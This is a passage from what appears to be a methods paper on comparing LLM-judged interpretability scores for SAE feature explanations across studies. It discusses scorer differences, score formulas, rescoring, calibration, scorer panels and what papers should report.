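| Boggust and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Same model | Detection and fuzzing, scored by balanced accuracy; clarity, responsiveness, purity, faithfulness |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemini Flash | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini | Simulation, detection, fuzzing, purity |
| *DECODE* | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Three metrics, including embedding scoring |
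| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B | Several | Fuzzing on 20 activating and 5 non-activating texts |

The name "Gemini Flash" covers several generations of model. Van der Ben and colleagues cite the technical report on Gemini 1.5, while Neuronpedia has used both 1.5 and 2.0.

Two works can also use the same scorer and protocol and still report different numbers. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the SAEBench pipeline they used to score 90 SAEs. The scorer receives an explanation and 14 shuffled windows of 21 tokens each. Two windows come from the feature's strongest activations, two from a sample weighted by activation, and ten from random places. The scorer lists the windows where it expects the feature to be active, and the score is the share of the 14 windows it classifies correctly.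 If the feature is inactive in all ten random windows, a scorer that lists no windows gets 10/14, or 0.71.

SAEBench's formula favours strict scorers. Suppose a strict scorer accepts 60% of activating texts and rejects 90% of the others, while a lenient one accepts 90% of activating texts and rejects 60% of the others. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.75, but SAEBench gives the strict scorer 0.81 and the lenient one 0.69. Plain accuracy on EleutherAI's detection set, where most texts are activating, would give the strict scorer 0.69 and the lenient one 0.81.

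The name of a score doesn't always identify its formula either. Wang and colleagues call their score the "average precision" of the judge's prediction, but their formula is accuracy. Average precision is also the formula for purity. Van der Ben and colleagues define detection and fuzzing scores as an AUC, another name for the AUROC described earlier. AUROC equals balanced accuracy when the scorer answers only yes or no. When the scorer returns probabilities, the two can differ a lot, as they did for Jev in fuzzing.

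### Rescoring everything with one scorer

The most reliable way to compare two studies is to rescore both sets of explanations with the same scorer, on new texts sampled the same way. At the prices that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues assumed, fuzzing 1,000 features from each study on 200 texts per feature costs about $27 with Llama 70B and $250 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Computing the activations on the new texts may cost more than scoring with Llama, at about $48 by Puri and colleagues' estimate. Running the same test on all 1.5 million GPT-2 features that EleutherAI considered explaining would cost about $20,000 with Llama and $186,000 with Claude.

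Rescoring is impossible if a study did not publish its explanations, and it can introduce a bias if the new scorer comes from the same family as one study's explainer. It also does not remove differences in how the explainers worked. In *DECODE*, Llama scores every explanation, but the GPT and Gemini explanations come from Neuronpedia, where those models saw examples prepared differently from Llama's. A gap between the explainers' scores could therefore come from the examples.

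### Converting one scorer's scores into another's

A cheaper method is to rescore a random subset of features with the other scorer and fit the calibration curve that EleutherAI suggested. With random mistakes, it is the straight line through 0.5 described earlier, where $x$ is the stronger scorer's balanced accuracy and $y$ the weaker one's:

$$y = 0.5 + b(x - 0.5), \qquad b = \frac{\bar{y} - 0.5}{\bar{x} - 0.5}$$

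Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over the subset. For Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.864) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.812) on Neuronpedia's 500 features, $b$ is 0.86. Taking $b$ from the averages is safer than fitting an ordinary regression line to the individual features, because random error in $x$ flattens that line. If the scores have a reliability of 0.70 and the two scorers' errors are independent, the fitted slope is 70% of the true one. Plotting the individual features is still useful for checking that the relation is linear.

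A subset of 200 features is enough for many purposes. Based on the rough standard error calculated for the Neuronpedia runs, it would estimate the average difference between two scorers to within about 0.016.

The subset has to be random. If a researcher rescored only features that got about 0.95, in a set with an average of 0.80 and a reliability of 0.70, the same scorer would give those features about $0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.15 = 0.905$ on new texts. If the researcher used a second scorer instead, they would wrongly count this drop as a difference between the scorers.

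Converting one scorer's scores to another's scale with a rising line can correct their level, but it leaves the features in the same order. The conversion is therefore suitable for comparing averages or moving a threshold, but not for predicting which features the other scorer would score highest.

A conversion fitted on one SAE may also fail on another, because $b$ depends on how often the scorer misapplies the explanations it is given. Suppose a scorer flips 5% of its verdicts on features for single words and 20% on features for grammatical patterns. In SAE 1, 80% of the features are for single words, and in SAE 2, 80% are for grammatical patterns. Suppose also that an error-free scorer would give every feature a score of 0.85.

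| | SAE 1 | SAE 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True $b$ | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Average from this scorer | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Converted with SAE 1's $b$ | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The conversion makes SAE 2 look 0.07 worse, although the two SAEs are equally well explained. Real SAEs do differ in this way. Boggust and colleagues wrote formal descriptions for 1,000 features per layer in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and found that later layers needed longer and more abstract descriptions. A conversion fitted on an early layer may therefore fail on a late layer of the same model.

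Scorers also make different kinds of mistakes under different protocols. When EleutherAI inspected features by hand, detection and fuzzing largely agreed on activating texts, but the scorer did badly at rejecting wrongly marked texts in fuzzing. A conversion factor fitted on detection scores would not account for those failures. Even within simulation, the ratio of Llama 8B's scores to Jev's changed with the test texts. A conversion is best treated as valid only for the SAE, explainer, protocol and model versions it was fitted on.

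### Comparing differences within one scorer

The third option, which requires no new scoring, is to ignore the absolute scores and compare how far each study's method beats a baseline judged by the same scorer. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose allow this comparison because they score both SAEs and skip transcoders (transcoders with an added linear connection from input to output) with Llama 3.1 70B. The last two columns are calculated from their scores for dictionaries with 32 active features per token.

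| Model under study | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Ratio above chance, fuzzing | Ratio above chance, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.746 | 0.864 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.784 | 0.895 | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.772 | 0.857 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.805 | 0.846 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

The ratio is the skip transcoder's score minus 0.5, divided by the SAE's score minus 0.5. This ratio is easier to compare across scorers than the plain gap between the two scores. A scorer that flips 11.5% of verdicts, as Llama 8B may do, would shrink the Pythia-160M gap from 0.118 to 0.091, but the ratio would stay at 1.48 because both scores' distances from chance shrink by the same factor. The ratios for detection and fuzzing are also close to each other here, though the same scorer produced both.

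This method needs a common baseline. If one study compares transcoders with its own SAEs and another compares a new SAE type with differently trained ones, the two gaps are measured from different baselines. The method also fails when the scorer handles the two sides of a comparison differently. Boggust and colleagues found that formal descriptions score about as well as English ones with GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini learned the formal language from a brief description and a few examples, and they saw it sometimes misread the notation while scoring. A scorer that knew the notation better might put the formal descriptions ahead. In their study with 24 people, participants did as well or better with formal descriptions on 9 of 12 features.

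Researchers who only want to rank SAEs can also avoid language-model scorers. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) evaluates SAEs using pairs of contrasting stories, with no outside model as judge, and reports a Spearman correlation of over 0.70 with SAEBench's results. If both measures' scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.70 would mean that they ranked about a quarter of all pairs of SAEs in opposite orders. This kind of benchmark can't help someone choose between two explanations of a feature.

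### An example: 0.85 against 0.81

Suppose study 1 reports an average fuzzing score of 0.85 with a Gemini scorer, and study 2 reports 0.81 with a Llama scorer. Each study scored 250 features, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across features. The 0.04 gap has a standard error of 0.013, so it looks clearly real.

On Neuronpedia, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave scores 0.052 higher than Llama did, probably for the same explanations. If that difference applied here, study 2's explanations would be better by 0.012, which is less than one standard error. If the 0.068 gap between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama on the first 50 features applied instead, study 2 would be ahead by 0.028. A reader who doesn't know which Gemini model study 1 used can't tell which correction to consider.

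Neither correction is good enough to conclude that study 2's explanations are better. The Neuronpedia gap comes from one layer of GPT-2 small, and from test items whose marks reveal most of the answers. It only shows that these two scorers can differ by 0.04 when the explanations are equally good.

The researcher could settle the matter by having Llama rescore study 1's explanations on texts drawn in the same way as study 2's. If they score 0.80, the published gap came from the scorers. If they score 0.84, study 1 leads by 0.03 under Llama too. Scoring study 2's explanations with Gemini would then show whether that lead depends on the scorer, and the crossed design for explainers and scorers can separate out any own-family advantage. Without any rescoring, the researcher can report only that the order of the two studies is unknown.

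### One fixed scorer or a panel

A panel averages the scores of several models, which reduces the effect of any one model's peculiarities. It also reduces any advantage an explainer gets from a scorer in its own family. If one of three scorers is from the explainer's family and its score is 0.03 higher as a result, the average rises by only 0.01.

The error in a panel's score depends on how the panel divides up the texts. Suppose each scorer's habits shift a feature's score with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a draw of 100 texts adds an error of 0.04. The table compares three ways of allocating 300 verdicts per feature, assuming that the scorers' habits are independent.

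| Design | Error in a feature's score |
|---|---|
| One scorer, 300 texts | 0.055 |
| Three scorers, the same 100 texts | 0.049 |
| Three scorers, 100 different texts each | 0.037 |

A panel's advantage is smaller if its scorers share biases, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges from different developers can agree with one another more than with people. A panel is also harder to reproduce, since the average changes if any member becomes unavailable. Papers that use a panel should therefore report each member's score as well as the average.

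*DECODE* combines three scores per explanation and calls the result a consensus among scorers, although Llama is the only language-model scorer, since embedding scoring does not need one. Combining metrics this way can reveal an explanation that does well on only one kind of test, but it can't reveal that Llama misreads the explanation.

For most purposes, money is better spent scoring all features with one fixed scorer and a random few hundred of them with a second scorer from another model family. Later studies can then use the same fixed scorer, and comparing the two scorers' results on the subset shows how much the scores depend on the choice of scorer.

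### Open and hosted scorers

The fixed scorer should preferably be an open model, because a provider may change or withdraw a hosted one. Karvonen and colleagues require every metric in their suite to be deterministic and reproducible, but their interpretability score depends on GPT-4o mini, a hosted model.

If a hosted scorer is clearly better, researchers can prepare for its withdrawal by keeping a reference set of a few hundred features with their explanations, test texts and activations. When the provider announces a replacement, they can score the set with both versions to estimate a conversion between the scores, which is no longer possible once the old version is gone. Publishing every individual answer also helps, because others can then recompute the scores without the original scorer, as Chen did with Neuronpedia's runs.

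Scores from the same open-weights model can still differ. A compressed copy, such as the one EleutherAI ran, may answer some items differently from the full-precision model. The scoring software also matters, since it chooses and marks the test texts. Neuronpedia's software did not record which version of the scoring code it used, so Chen had to infer it. This was easier because the marking logic had not changed after November 2024. For the items that Chen built with EleutherAI's delphi and with SAEBench, the paper gives the exact code revisions.

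A fixed open scorer becomes outdated. If explainers start to write longer and more exact explanations, an old scorer may misapply them, which would hide the improvement. Periodically rescoring the reference set with a newer model would reveal this.

### What to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist with five entries: the corpus, how the researchers sampled the activating texts, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It doesn't include the scorer. The checklist covers the sources of variation in their experiments, which all used the same scorer. They list variation between scorers as a limitation, so the omission is not evidence that the scorer doesn't matter.

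A paper that reports explanation scores should add the following:

- The scorer's name and exact version, including any compression of an open model. Without it, a reader can't rerun the scorer or judge whether a gap between two papers is larger than the gap between their scorers.
- The full prompt and the number of texts in it. The prompt influences how strictly the scorer treats partial matches, and a scorer that sees 14 texts together, as in SAEBench, can compare them with one another.
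- The read-out and the formula. Simulated activations can come from probabilities or from written numbers, and "accuracy" can be plain or balanced. The numbers of activating and non-activating texts belong here too.
- The explainer and its family. If it is related to the scorer, the score may include an own-family advantage.
- A control score from the same scorer with shuffled explanations. A score of 0.75 is well above chance in balanced accuracy but barely better than always answering no in SAEBench.
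- Scores from at least two draws of test texts, with the correlation between them. Otherwise a reader can't tell a difference between scorers from the effect of new texts.

A score and the details needed to compare it with others fit into a few lines, as in this entry with invented numbers: "Fuzzing, balanced accuracy 0.81 on draw 1 and 0.80 on draw 2 (rank correlation between draws 0.74); shuffled explanations 0.52. Scorer: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 4-bit, written yes-or-no answers, five texts per prompt, prompt in the appendix. Explainer: Gemini 2.0 Flash. 250 random features, 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per draw. Second scorer on the same features and texts: GPT-4o mini, 0.84."
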